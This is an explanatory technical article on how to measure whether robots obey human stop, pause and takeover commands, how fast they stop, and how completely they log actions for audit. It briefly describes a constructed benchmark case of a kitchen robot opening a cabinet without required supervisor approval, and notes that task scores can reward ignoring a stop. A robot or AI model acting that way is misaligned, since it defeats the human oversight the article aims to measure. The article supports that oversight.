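# Measuring how promptly robots obey human override and how completely they log their actions

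## Override commands, safe states and audit trails

An override command is any human instruction that should take precedence over what a robot is doing, such as an instruction to stop, pause, change tasks or hand over control. An audit trail is a time-ordered record that lets an outsider establish later what the robot did, why, and on whose authority. Engineers can measure how promptly a robot obeys override commands and how completely it records its actions. Both depend on the whole machine, including its brakes and wiring, not only on its software.

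Suppose a laboratory uses a mobile manipulator, a robot arm on a self-driving base, to carry trays of glassware between rooms. The arm begins to swing while the base is still rolling. A technician thinks it will hit a colleague and presses the red button on the robot's side. Two seconds later the robot has stopped, but the tray is on the floor and the colleague has a cut hand. The next day, an investigator wants to know when the button's signal reached the motors and whether the arm kept moving after the base stopped. The investigator also wants to know whether the gripper let go because the stop cut its power or the tray was already slipping, who was in control of the robot when the swing started, and whether anyone had approved the swing.

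### What counts as obeying

The red button triggers an emergency stop, a manual stop function meant to avert harm. ABB's *What is an emergency stop?*, a page from the robot maker's manuals, defines it as a state that overrides every other control, ends all the hazards the robot controls, removes drive power from the motors, and lasts until a person resets it by hand. A robot that halts at once but starts moving again when its program sends the next waypoint has therefore not obeyed the command.

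The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, requires a protective stop to end only the hazardous functions that the protective devices are there to control, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. A light curtain or laser scanner usually triggers the stop, so it is often not a human command. An operator can command it with the enabling device, a handheld switch that permits motion only while held in its middle position. According to Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*, this design stops the robot whether the operator lets go in surprise or clenches in panic. The revised standard also sets a higher default reliability level for the protective stop than for the emergency stop. A plausible reason is that people rely on the protective stop all day, while they use the emergency stop when something else has already gone wrong.

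The same revision adds a safety function for the normal stop, which a worker uses at the end of a shift. IBF Solutions says the function is meant to discourage people from using the emergency stop as an off switch and to ensure that the robot stops safely, for instance without dropping its load.

A pause command asks the robot to hold still and keep its place in the task. Resuming is the difficult part. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey from the company laboratory SparkLab and several universities in China and Hong Kong, says that a robot should resume only once the problem is resolved and someone has reauthorized it. By that standard, a robot that pauses promptly but resumes by itself ten seconds later has disobeyed, and a test that ended after five seconds would not detect the failure.

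Some override commands restrict what a robot does while letting it keep working. A person may order it to slow down, stay out of a zone or leave a particular cupboard shut. On an industrial robot, the simplest example is reduced speed, which ISO 10218 caps at 250 millimetres per second. To obey, the robot must slow to within the limit and stay there until someone lifts it. A test for standstill cannot measure this, so the tester has to measure speed or position for as long as the order holds.

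Finally, a takeover moves control from the robot to a person or from one person to another. Refusing a takeover can be the right response. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a technical manual from the US workplace safety agency, describes a rule called single point of control, under which no other source can override the one commanding the robot's motion. A robot that ignores movement commands from a second operator's laptop may be following that rule. The rule limits who can set the robot moving, and by ABB's definition the emergency stop takes priority over it. A compliance rate is the share of override commands after which the robot does what was ordered within a stated time. Anyone computing one needs a list of who may give which commands before counting a refusal as a failure. The SparkLab survey also recommends recording whether the recipient of a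 takeover assumed control, because otherwise each party may expect the other to act.

### Stop categories and the safe state

The command "stop" does not specify how the motion should end. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power.

A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. Universal Robots' *Glossary* calls this an uncontrolled stop, in which each joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path. The company uses it when the robot exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related parts of its control system develop a fault. In *Stop Category*, the Korean manufacturer Rainbow Robotics warns of brake wear and advises against this type of stop unless it is unavoidable.

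In a category 1 stop, the motors keep their power while they brake the arm along its path, and lose it once the arm is still. Universal Robots uses this for the emergency stop. A category 2 stop brakes the robot in the same controlled way but leaves the power on so the motors can hold position. The company gives the example of a person breaking a light curtain. The robot halts, the safety system checks that it stays halted, and work can resume easily.

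The names in the previous section do not determine these categories. ABB's emergency stop is category 0 by default, though the company prefers category 1. For protective stops, ABB's *Safety manual for robot* offers category 0 or 1, while Universal Robots uses category 2. An investigator who reads only that "the robot made an emergency stop" therefore cannot tell whether the arm stayed on its path or whether power remained afterwards. The category numbers also do not rank the stops by safety, since cutting power to an arm that holds something heavy may be the worst available choice.

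Each of these commands is meant to bring the robot to a safe state, the condition it should reach after the override. For a fixed arm in a cage, that is nearly always standstill. Standstill may be unsafe for a robot that balances on two legs, supports a patient or holds a pan of hot oil, and the SparkLab survey concludes that no universally safe response exists. Depending on its task and body, the robot may need to retreat under control, settle into a stable crouch, set down its load or hand control to a person. Even for the fixed arm, reaching standstill is not quite enough, because the European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires that a stopped part either stay in position or drift only harmlessly.

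Someone has to write down the safe state for each task before the trial. Otherwise, the tester decides afterward whether a robot that took four seconds to lower a tray was slow to obey or acted correctly.

### Where an override enters the robot

A robot has several layers of control, and commands can enter at different layers. The table shows a common arrangement, although products vary and some merge two of the layers.

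| Layer | What it does | Overrides that enter here | What it typically records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator interface | Buttons, handheld pendant, touchscreen, microphone or remote console | Pause, new task, takeover | Commands sent, log-ins |
| Planner or learned policy | Chooses the next step of the task, or turns camera images straight into movements | Spoken or typed instructions | Goals, plans, model outputs |
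| Motion controller | Turns a chosen movement into joint positions and speeds | Program stop, speed change | Joint data, warnings, errors |
| Safety controller | Watches stop inputs and limits, and can halt the robot whatever the layers above want | Emergency stop, protective stop, enabling device, reduced speed | Which input or limit triggered a stop |
| Motor drives and brakes | Turn electrical power into force, and hold the joints | Removal of power | Currents, drive faults |

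The red button is physically part of the operator interface, but its signal normally skips the planner and goes to the safety controller, because braking and balance need a predictable response and planning is slow and varies in timing. The SparkLab survey also argues that the task model should not be able to override local force and collision protection. On Universal Robots' arms, the safety functions run on two independent channels that monitor each other, so a single fault does not disable them.

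Because the stop bypasses the planner, the planner's record still shows a tray delivery in progress unless the lower layers report the stop to it. After the reset, the robot may then try to set down a tray that has already fallen and broken. The investigator then has two conflicting logs of what the robot was doing, each accurate about its own layer.

A high-level command such as "Wait, not that cupboard" can convey meaning that a stop circuit cannot, but it works only if the interface, planner and motion controller all work. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate software layer between the robot's planner and physical execution. This layer checks each action against explicit rules and accepts human overrides, so an override does not depend on the planner. It still depends on the software running, which is a much weaker assurance than a pair of monitored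 circuits.

### Debugging logs, event recorders and audit trails

Nearly every robot keeps logs, but most of them exist to help engineers repair the robot, so having logs does not by itself establish an adequate audit trail. Opentrons' *Flex Log Files* describes a laboratory robot that writes constantly to several files, each covering a different part of the machine. Nobody needs to open these files in normal operation, but the support team may request them after a malfunction. These debugging logs contain whatever the programmers thought would help them find a fault, and their contents can change with the next software update.

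An event recorder stores a fixed set of physical quantities around a triggering moment, like the crash recorder in a car. Universal Robots' *UR Log Viewer* (2023), a manual for the company's diagnostic software, shows both this kind of record and a log on one robot. The log history lists information messages, warnings and errors, with codes and times. The flight reports plot position, velocity, acceleration, current and torque for each joint at the moment of a fault. Such a plot could show the investigator in the laboratory whether the arm kept moving after the base had stopped. But the manual ties these recordings to faults, so if a person pressed stop and the robot stopped as designed, the only record might be a line in the log history.

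She could not learn from either record who approved the swing. For that she would need an audit trail, which *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes as a sufficiently complete trace of what happened, why and under whose authority. The benchmark scores both override and audit, and the items it lists for the trail include who requested the action, who executed it, what policy check the system applied and whether an override or review took place. For a handover of control, the SparkLab survey would add when authority changed and what information the transfer was based on.

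The volume of data a robot logs is a poor guide to whether it has an event recorder or an audit trail. A log of a thousand joint readings per second works well as an event recorder, but it is useless as an audit trail if it doesn't record who issued the command. A list of approvals with no measurement of motion shows that someone ordered a stop, but not whether the robot stopped. An investigator needs both kinds of record and a recorded link between them, so that she can match a specific button press to a specific deceleration.

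### Why measure the two together

After an incident, the log is often the only evidence that anyone issued an override. People remember pressing the button but can't reliably say when to the second, and most workplaces have no camera pointed at the robot. If the log has no record of the command, investigators can't tell whether the robot ignored an override or nobody issued one.

The same problem distorts compliance rates computed from a robot fleet's own logs. If the logs contain only the commands that reached the safety controller, every button press lost to a loose cable or a dropped radio packet is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. The rate could be 100 per cent for a fleet that regularly fails to respond to people's commands. To catch this, a tester needs to check the logs against an instrument outside the robots' own software, such as a camera or a power meter.

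An override can also damage the record of itself. ABB's emergency stop disconnects all power from the robot except the circuits for releasing the brakes by hand, whereas its protective stop disconnects only the motors, according to ABB's *What is a safety stop?*. If the stop cuts power to the computer that writes the log, the last moments before the cut may never reach storage, and those are the moments an investigator is asking about. Designers can avoid this. The European Union regulation requires means of isolating a machine from its energy sources, but it lets certain circuits stay live to hold parts or protect information. A laboratory that tests stopping and logging separately, with the power on throughout, would not discover whether its robot has this problem.

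Task success, the usual score for robots, measures neither how promptly a robot obeys an override nor how completely it logs its actions. A robot can finish a thousand deliveries without anyone pressing stop, so its score doesn't show whether it would obey. When someone does press stop, the score can favor a robot that ignores the command, because obeying usually leaves the task unfinished and ignoring it may not. For this reason, the SparkLab survey separates "safe failure" from "unsafe success", which means completing a task by breaking a safety, procedural or authority constraint. Qin and colleagues illustrate the logging problem with a constructed example in which two kitchen robots each bring a mug to the table. One opened a cabinet without asking for the required supervisor's approval, and its trace contains no decision about whether it was allowed to. The other asked first, and its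 trace shows the blocked attempt, the request, the approval and the opening.

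## Timing the path from a human command to a changed motion

Override latency is the time from the issue of an override command to a stated end event. In the laboratory accident it was about two seconds, from the press of the button to standstill. That figure doesn't tell the investigator whether the signal travelled slowly, the controller was slow to switch to a stop or the arm needed a long time to brake. It also leaves out the moments before the press, when the technician had to see the swing, judge it dangerous and reach for the button. Two sums cover the whole path:

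human time = noticing + deciding + acting

machine time = device + link + detection + control decision + braking

Human time ends and machine time begins when the button's contacts change state. A spoken order has no such instant, so a tester must state whether the clock starts at the first word or the last.

### From the press to the safe state

A button or handheld unit turns the operator's press into a signal, and a cable or radio link carries it to the robot. The robot detects the signal when it next reads its inputs. Its controller then selects a response, and the motors or brakes slow the machine until it reaches the safe state.

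In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens quantified the delays in such a chain. They used a Unitree G1, a walking humanoid that carried small cubes between two stations. A light curtain guarded the open side of its workspace, and the stop message reached the robot over a wireless network.

| Step | Time | Origin of the number |
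|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Input module passes the signal on | 4–10 ms | Configured setting |
| Safety controller completes a cycle | 15–40 ms | Measured |
| Wireless network carries the stop message | 30–39 ms, with a cut-off of up to 192 ms | Measured and configured |
| Robot's computer receives it | 5–20 ms | Measured from the robot's log |
| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms | Measured with synchronized video |

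When someone presses the emergency stop, the button's contacts take the place of the light curtain. The last column matters because only a measurement shows what a part did, which may differ from what its data sheet or setting specifies.

The steps before the mechanical stop take 65 to 120 ms in total, so timing only the electronics would miss most of the delay. Ding and colleagues put the worst case for the whole chain at about 1.1 seconds, which is consistent with the 39 ms wireless delay. The stop messages also serve as a heartbeat, a periodic signal whose absence for a set time makes the robot stop. The robot may wait up to 192 ms before it treats the link as lost. With 192 ms in the sum, the worst case is nearly 1.3 seconds. The team also cut the communication in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time.

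The table has no separate line for the control decision, but the time it takes must be included in the last two rows, and it can be large. *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) measured how long a robot's software took to switch from one control behaviour to another, with 100 switches per design. With ros2_control, an open-source control framework, the switch took about 210 ms on average. A different controller design cut that to 1.8 ms, and an improved version of it to 0.01 ms. A pause command that needs such a switch could therefore add a fifth of a second before braking begins, even on a robot with a fast network and fast brakes. A stop that goes straight to the safety controller would avoid that delay.

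Detection adds a delay that varies from one press to the next. A controller that reads its inputs every 40 ms may detect a press immediately or only at the end of the cycle, so the average wait is 20 ms. A single fast trial may only mean that the press came just before a read. The average delays of the links add up to the average total delay, but their 95th percentiles do not add up this way, because different links are rarely slow on the same press. Adding the maximum delay of every link gives a safe but usually pessimistic upper bound on the total.

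### Where the clock starts and stops

Published tests of stop functions end at different events. *Development of an Autonomous Driving Vehicle for Garbage Collection in Residential Areas* describes a refuse truck with four emergency stop buttons. Its engineers pressed each one and recorded when the software's emergency status signal switched on. The signal came on immediately, which confirms that the vehicle registers the press, but the truck has not yet started to slow down at that point.

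*Athena* (2026), which presents a tracked rescue robot, reports a much larger test of a radio emergency stop. The engineers wired the remote sender to the power output of the robot's stop board and toggled the stop 1,000 times in each of five settings, from a clear view at 12 metres to a building wall in between. They measured how long power took to return after the command to release the stop. They timed the release because it isolates the radio transmission from the time the voltage takes to drain away and from a safety timeout that cuts power when no message arrives for 300 ms. Those two delays can matter to someone standing next to the robot, and so does the time the tracks take to stop turning.

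Starting the clock late can exaggerate a system's speed just as much. In *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), cameras watch for people entering a high-risk zone around a robot arm. The researchers started the clock when the system sent its message that someone was in the zone, after the cameras and the recognition software had done their work. The average stop took less than 86 ms, against a reference value of 400 ms. They attribute the gap to the type of stop, because the reference assumed a power cut and their system held the arm in position under power. They also conclude that the robot is guaranteed to stop before a collision, because the averages were shorter than the 85.8 ms they had calculated for the worst case. The averages don't support that guarantee, because each test had 20 zone changes and several individual stops could have been slower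 than the limit.

Robot makers usually quote a stopping time, which runs from the stop signal to the end of hazardous motion. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop*, for example, plots motor speed and marks the moment the emergency stop or safeguard opens. A buyer who fits such a robot with a wireless stop unit has to add the delay of the unit and its radio link to the manufacturer's figure.

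### Instruments and their clocks

A tester can wire a spare contact on the button to a data recorder, or to a small lamp that a high-speed camera films along with the robot. With the lamp, the press and the motion appear in the same recording, so the same clock times both.

Each instrument for measuring the motion has different limitations. Video captures everything that moves, including a tray swinging in the gripper. An encoder, which measures a joint's angle, is far more precise but cannot detect the arm flexing or the load swaying after the joint has stopped. An accelerometer on the gripper clearly shows when braking starts but is poor at showing when motion ends, because acceleration is zero both at constant speed and at rest. The tester can split the machine time further by adding a bus tap, a passive device that records when each message passes along the robot's data cable. Placing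 the tap where the radio receiver joins the robot's network lets the tester separate the link's delay from delays inside the robot.

The sampling rate limits how precisely each of these instruments can time an event. A camera at 30 frames per second takes a picture every 33 ms, and an event between two pictures shows up only in the later one. The measured interval between two such events can therefore be wrong by up to 33 ms in either direction, with a standard deviation of about 14 ms (the frame time divided by √6). At 240 frames per second, the maximum error is about 4 ms. Repeating the test averages out this error, but the average still includes the controller's wait for its next cycle, which is a real delay that the person in front of the robot also experiences.

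Clock offset is more dangerous because it produces no visible scatter. If the robot's clock runs 40 ms ahead of the tester's, a message that took 60 ms appears to have taken 100. If it runs 80 ms behind, the message appears to arrive 20 ms before anyone sent it. The usual remedy is an exchange of messages. The tester's computer sends a message at time t1, the robot receives it at t2 and replies at t3, and the reply arrives at t4. The computer reads t1 and t4 from its own clock, and the robot reads t2 and t3 from its clock. The estimated offset is then

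offset = ((t2 − t1) + (t3 − t4)) / 2

This estimate is exact only when messages take equally long in both directions. If the outgoing message takes 70 ms and the reply takes 10 ms, the estimate is off by half the difference, or 30 ms, and a busy radio link can easily be that uneven. Clocks also drift. Two clocks whose rates differ by 20 parts per million move 72 ms apart in an hour, so a test that lasts an afternoon needs a clock check at the start and end. A good check is to send a single electrical pulse to both devices, which should give it the same timestamp.

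*Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024), a project on teaching robots with handheld grippers, shows how to measure the delay of the instruments. The researchers pointed the robot's camera at a monitor that displayed the current computer time as a changing QR code. They calculated the camera's delay by subtracting the time in the QR code and the monitor's known delay from the time the frame arrived. Both times came from one computer, so there was no clock offset to correct. For the arm's position sensors, they subtracted the time the robot sent a reading from the time it was received, which works only if both times come from a shared clock. To measure how far a robot arm lagged behind its commands, they shifted the recorded path in time until it best matched the commanded one. This gives the average lag over a whole movement, so it would be little use for timing a single stop.

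### One stop, two figures

The following timeline is invented. A technician in the laboratory stops the mobile manipulator with a handheld radio unit. A camera films a lamp wired to the unit's button at 240 frames per second, and a bus tap records messages arriving at the robot.

| Time after press | Event | Where it shows up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Button contacts change state | Lamp, on camera |
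| 15 ms | Handheld unit sends its message | Nowhere |
| 85 ms | Message reaches the robot | Bus tap |
| 110 ms | Software reads the message and logs "command received" | Robot's log |
| 118 ms | Controller switches to the stop routine | Robot's log |
| 130 ms | Joints begin to slow | Encoder |
| 230 ms | Joint speed falls below a threshold and the software logs "stopped" | Robot's log |
| 310 ms | Arm and tray are still | Camera |

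The robot's log gives 120 ms for this stop, from "command received" at 110 ms to "stopped" at 230 ms. The camera gives 310 ms. Of the 190 ms difference, 110 ms passed before the software wrote its first entry and 80 ms passed after its last, while the joints moved through their final fraction of a degree and the tray swayed in the gripper. Sampling error can account for about 4 ms at this frame rate. Clock offset can't account for any of the difference, because each figure is the time between two readings of a single clock. Offset would matter if the tester subtracted the robot's timestamps from the camera's, for instance to find out when "command received" happened relative to the press.

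The robot's software can timestamp a command only after reading it, so the log omits the time the message spent in the air or waiting in a queue. If the radio link had taken 500 ms instead of 70, the log would still show 120 ms. A company that measures override latency from its robots' logs could therefore miss a failing radio network.

By choosing other events from the same timeline, a tester can get nearly any figure:

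| Start event | End event | Override latency |
|---|---|---|
| "Command received" in the log | Joints begin to slow | 20 ms |
| Button press | "Command received" in the log | 110 ms |
| "Command received" in the log | "Stopped" in the log | 120 ms |
| Button press | Joints begin to slow | 130 ms |
| Message reaches the robot | Arm and tray are still | 225 ms |
| Button press | Arm and tray are still | 310 ms |

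All six are correct, so a brochure could truthfully advertise a 20 ms response for this robot, but that figure would not help anyone decide how close to stand.

### How long people take

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divided the human part into perception, decision and hand movement. Perception typically takes 50 to 200 ms and longer when the movement is hard to see. For the hand they used Fitts' law, which relates the time of a reach to the distance D of the hand from the button and the button's size S:

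reach time = k × log2(D/S + 0.5), where k is about 70 to 120 ms

A hand 30 centimetres from a 4-centimetre button takes 210 to 360 ms to reach it. From 6 centimetres away, it takes a third as long, or 70 to 120 ms.

Helander and colleagues treated the decision to press the stop button as a signal detection problem. The operator watches movements that are mostly harmless and has to choose how alarming one must look before pressing. Raising that threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. They point out that an operator who expects trouble for halting the line, or a laborious restart, may set the threshold too high. If so, making the robot easier to restart could get people to press sooner, without any change to its electronics.

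In a pilot experiment, nine men watched a robot arm move back and forth and pressed a button when it went past its target, which happened three times in each run of 20 to 30 movements. The men took about 400 ms to react when the arm moved at 15 centimetres per second, 310 ms at 25 and 250 ms at 45, presumably because a faster overrun is easier to notice. The arm still went further past the target at the highest speed (10.9 centimetres) than at the lowest (6 centimetres). Dividing these distances by the speeds gives almost exactly the reported reaction times, so those times may include the time the arm took to respond to the button.

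The men knew what to look for. An earlier experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues (1984), which Helander and colleagues recount, came closer to surprising its subjects. Each subject pressed a button that should have raised the robot, and the robot moved towards him instead. The subjects hit the stop button after 0.53 seconds on average. The experimenters took the time two standard deviations above that average, 1.42 seconds, and used it to derive a speed limit of 14 centimetres per second for a robot being taught at close range. At that speed the arm travels about 20 centimetres in 1.42 seconds, which is roughly the closest a worker's face might be. At the 25 centimetres per second that ISO 10218 allows, it would travel more than 35.

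Some studies report much shorter times, usually because of when they start the timer. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, wired the stop button of a mock control pendant to a millisecond timer. Twelve men rested three fingers on a touch pad, watched an industrial robot work, and let go to press the button when the robot moved erratically. Average times ranged from 110 ms for a large button on the front of the pendant to 169 ms for a small one on its left side. But the timer started when the fingers left the pad, after the men had noticed the fault and decided to act. The study is therefore good evidence about where to put the button, but provides almost no evidence about how soon a person will press it.

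Even the moment when a person notices is hard to determine outside such experiments. *Somatic Safety* (2025) includes a transcript of a video from a February 2024 workshop, where a robot arm moved around a dancer while a second person held her hand over a red button. At 20 seconds, the man at the software console made a worried noise and stood up. At 27 seconds, the arm changed direction and moved quickly towards the dancer's legs. At 29 seconds, it came close to the dancer's thigh, and the second person pressed the button. Her reaction time was nine seconds, two seconds or a fraction of a second, depending on which moment counts as the start of the danger.

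Some people never press the stop button. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* counted how often subjects failed to respond to an unexpected movement and measured how far the arm overran when they did respond. A miss has no reaction time, so the average reaction time leaves out the most dangerous cases. A report on human reaction times should give the share of misses next to the average.

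An untrained person without a button within reach can take far longer. In March 2026 a dancing humanoid at a hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, knocked tableware off a table, and ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026) shows employees trying to hold it. VnExpress' *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* reports that one employee grabbed it from behind while trying to open its control app, and two more came to help, ducking to avoid its arms. The robot carried on for another minute, according to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*. The restaurant blamed human error and denied a programming malfunction. A bystander's video can't show when a stop command reached the robot, so we can't tell how much of that minute passed before the staff sent the command and how much passed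 before the robot responded. But having to open a phone app while restraining a robot delays the override, however fast the robot responds afterwards.

### When the robot asks for help

In the cases so far, a person notices the trouble unprompted, but a robot may also stop and ask for a decision or ask someone to take control. Escalation-to-intervention time is the interval from that request to the person's intervention. *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction* (Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues, 2006) describes a closely related measure, intervention response time, and divides it into the time to deliver the request, notice it, understand the situation and plan a response, and carry out that response. The paper attributes the delivery time to the system and the rest to the interface and the task. It also allows timing to start when the operator recognizes the problem, which excludes any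 time the request sat unread on a screen, even if that was ten minutes.

Qin and colleagues list escalation-to-intervention time and override latency as separate metrics, but their kitchen example confuses the two. The supervisor's approval arrives 1.2 seconds after the robot's request, and they record those 1.2 seconds as override latency. Most of that delay would come from the supervisor. If she had been on the phone for a minute before approving, the robot's override latency would have been recorded as a minute, even though the robot was no slower.

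The largest body of measurements on people answering such requests comes from automated driving, where a car asks its driver to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they weren't using a handheld device or doing a visual task, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They also responded faster to requests by sound or vibration than to purely visual ones. The researchers found no consistent effect of age. The average takeover time and its standard deviation rose together, so conditions that slow drivers down also make their response times less predictable. In a later review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, takeover times were 64.7 per cent shorter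 with takeover alerts and 14.8 per cent shorter with head-up displays.

The same factors probably affect robot operators, though the times themselves may not transfer. A driver sits facing the road with the controls at hand, while someone supervising ten delivery robots must first work out which one needs help and what is in front of it. Many driving studies also stop timing when the driver first touches the brake or steering wheel, before the driver has fully understood the situation. Because earlier experience affects reaction times, a subject's second trial no longer measures how an unprepared person reacts.

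### Scoring the person and the machine separately

For a colleague in the robot's path, only the total of human and machine delay matters. In *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments*, four people pressed a button to stop a descending robot arm as close as they could to an egg without touching it. The researchers added a constant 50 ms machine delay to every condition to simulate slower computing. If an egg breaks in such a test, the break alone doesn't show whether the person pressed late or the arm responded late. *Athena* likewise compares its radio delay with human reaction time, and finds that in the worst case the link doubles the reaction time.

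A score that combines human response time with machine time would hide most changes in the robot. The response times of Sugimoto's subjects had a standard deviation of about 445 ms. Suppose a software update adds 50 ms to the machine time. If the clock starts at the onset of danger, a tester would need roughly 1,200 trials with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the 5 per cent significance level. If the clock starts at button contact and the machine time varies by only 10 ms, a handful of trials is enough.

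The human and machine parts of the delay also have to be shortened in different ways. A manufacturer can shorten the radio delay and state an upper limit for the machine time under given conditions, but no one can state such a limit for the human time, because the person may be looking the other way. The employer can move the button closer, choose an audible alert and train the staff, but a test of the robot alone does not measure the effect of these changes. In *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*, Pina, Donmez and Cummings (2008) put machine behaviour and human behaviour in separate classes of metrics and recommend taking at least one measure from each.

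A risk assessment then has to add these times together. For an arm moving at 250 millimetres per second, a slow operator's 1.42 seconds and the invented machine's 310 ms total 1.73 seconds, or about 43 centimetres of travel, slightly less because the arm slows as it brakes. Using the 120 ms in the robot's log instead of the 310 ms would give 38 centimetres, and leaving out the operator's time would give 8.

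## How long and how far a moving robot takes to stop

Braking usually takes most of the machine time, as it did on Ding and colleagues' humanoid. Makers of industrial arms have published braking times in a common format for more than a decade, so buyers can compare them between robots more easily than any other part of override latency.

### Speed, delay and braking

A robot keeps its full speed until its motors or brakes start to slow it. If it moves at speed v, carries on for a delay t and then slows at a constant rate a, it covers a distance of

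d = v·t + v²/(2a)

and comes to rest after t + v/a. Suppose the laboratory's mobile manipulator rolls at 1.0 metre per second, starts to brake after 0.2 seconds and then slows at 2.5 m/s². It travels 0.20 metres before braking and another 0.20 metres while braking, and the whole stop takes 0.6 seconds.

| Speed | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total distance | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
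| 0.5 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.05 m | 0.15 m | 0.4 s |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m | 0.6 s |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.80 m | 1.20 m | 1.0 s |

Doubling the speed from 1 to 2 metres per second increases the stopping time by two thirds but triples the stopping distance, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. *Criteria based evaluation of stopping trajectories in serial manipulators*, an analysis of a six-axis industrial arm, also found that speed affected stopping more than posture or load did. Below 1 metre per second, halving this robot's delay saves more distance than doubling its braking force. Above that speed, doubling the braking force saves more.

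Multiplying the whole stopping time by half the robot's initial speed underestimates the stopping distance, because the robot does not slow during the delay before braking. Half the initial speed is the correct average for steady braking only. *Safe physical HRI* (2019), a paper on people and robot arms sharing a workspace, uses half the arm's top speed in this way to allow for slowing down. For the robot in the example, this method gives 0.30 metres instead of 0.40.

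### What manufacturers have to report

A robot arm's stopping distance depends on which joint is moving, because each joint moves a different mass, and on how far the arm is stretched out. ISO 10218-1, the part of the robot standard for manufacturers, covers this in an annex that they must follow to claim conformity. This is Annex B, "Stopping time and distance metric", in the previous edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (2011), and Annex H in the February 2025 edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements*.

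Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance When Safeguard is Open* lists test conditions based on the 2011 annex. One joint moves at a time, and the stop signal arrives when the joint is at top speed in the middle of its range. Epson gives results at 33, 66 and 100 per cent of the maximum speed, payload and arm extension, or 27 combinations for each joint if a manufacturer tests them all.

Doosan Robotics' *Measurement Methods and Conditions* covers the base, shoulder and elbow, the joints that travel furthest in a stop. For a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, Doosan tests all three joints at maximum speed, extension and load. For a category 1 stop, which brakes the robot under control before cutting the power, Doosan tests the base and shoulder at the three percentage steps.

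Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the two editions in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. They report that the new annex adds category 2 stops, in which the power stays on, and applies only to robots without a safety function that limits stopping time or distance. They also list the 33, 66 and 100 per cent steps as changes, although Epson and Doosan already used those steps under the 2011 edition.

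Under the exemption, a buyer receives a stopping limit instead of curves. A limiting function slows the arm whenever its speed, load and posture would make a stop exceed that limit, so an engineer can plan a workcell using the limit itself. To check the function, a tester has to trigger stops in the worst postures and with the heaviest loads, because an easy stop would meet the limit even if the function had failed.

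Both kinds of data will remain in use for years. The foreword to the European version, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), gives national standards bodies until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting standards, and the new edition doesn't apply to robots built before its publication. The new edition also excludes hazards caused by the movement of a mobile platform under an arm, so the laboratory could have complete ISO 10218-1 data for its manipulator's arm and still not know how far the base rolls after someone presses the button.

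### Stops measured on real arms

ABB's *Stopping distance / time* (2021) gives test results for a small arm, the IRB 1200-7/0.7. One joint moved at maximum speed, with the arm fully extended and carrying its maximum load.

| Cause of the stop | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop, category 0 | 0.23 s | 0.24 s | 0.21 s |
| Program stop, category 1 | 0.43 s | 0.40 s | 0.40 s |
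| Failure of the main power supply | 0.25 s | 0.22 s | 0.31 s |

The controlled stop took 1.7 to 1.9 times as long as the category 0 stop, but it keeps the arm on its path. Axis 3 took 50% longer to stop after a main supply failure than in the emergency stop, even though both remove power. Cutting the main supply in a test is therefore not a substitute for pressing the emergency stop button.

The figures are for one joint moving alone, but most useful tasks move several. *Robot stopping distances and times*, from ABB's specification for another arm, the CRB 1300, states that stops can be longer when several joints move and that category 0 is not always the worst case. Doosan notes that because its shoulder and elbow axes are parallel, the jolt from a forced stop in one of these joints may make the other slip.

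A stop can also take longer than the published figures. The category 0 values in Yaskawa's *Stopping Angle And Time At The Emergency Stop* are averages from tests and simulations, so some stops will exceed them. Epson's curves describe a robot that works properly. To allow for a single failure, Epson adds 500 ms to the stopping time, which is more than the duration of any stop in ABB's table. It also assumes that each joint keeps moving until it hits its mechanical end stop.

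Measurements from research laboratories are harder to compare with these data sheets. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) describes experiments, repeated ten times, in which a real UR10e arm stopped after touching an obstacle. The median time from detected contact to full stop was 0.22 seconds, and the median distance was 1.5 centimetres. These medians suggest that the arm averaged only about 7 centimetres per second during the stop, which would explain much of the short distance.

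*Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* compared stops under power with a reference for a power cut, so its comparison can't confirm or refute a manufacturer's figure either. Checking such a figure would require repeated stops of the same category, with the same joint, speed, load and extension, and a report of the slowest stop as well as the average.

A user can measure a robot's stopping time and distance on site. *Safety Response Time and Safe Stopping Distance*, part of a robot manual, describes a procedure in which the user runs the robot, starts logging, presses the emergency stop and keeps logging until the arm is still. The user should run the real task with the real gripper and load, because the standard test has neither.

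### Load, posture, wear and temperature

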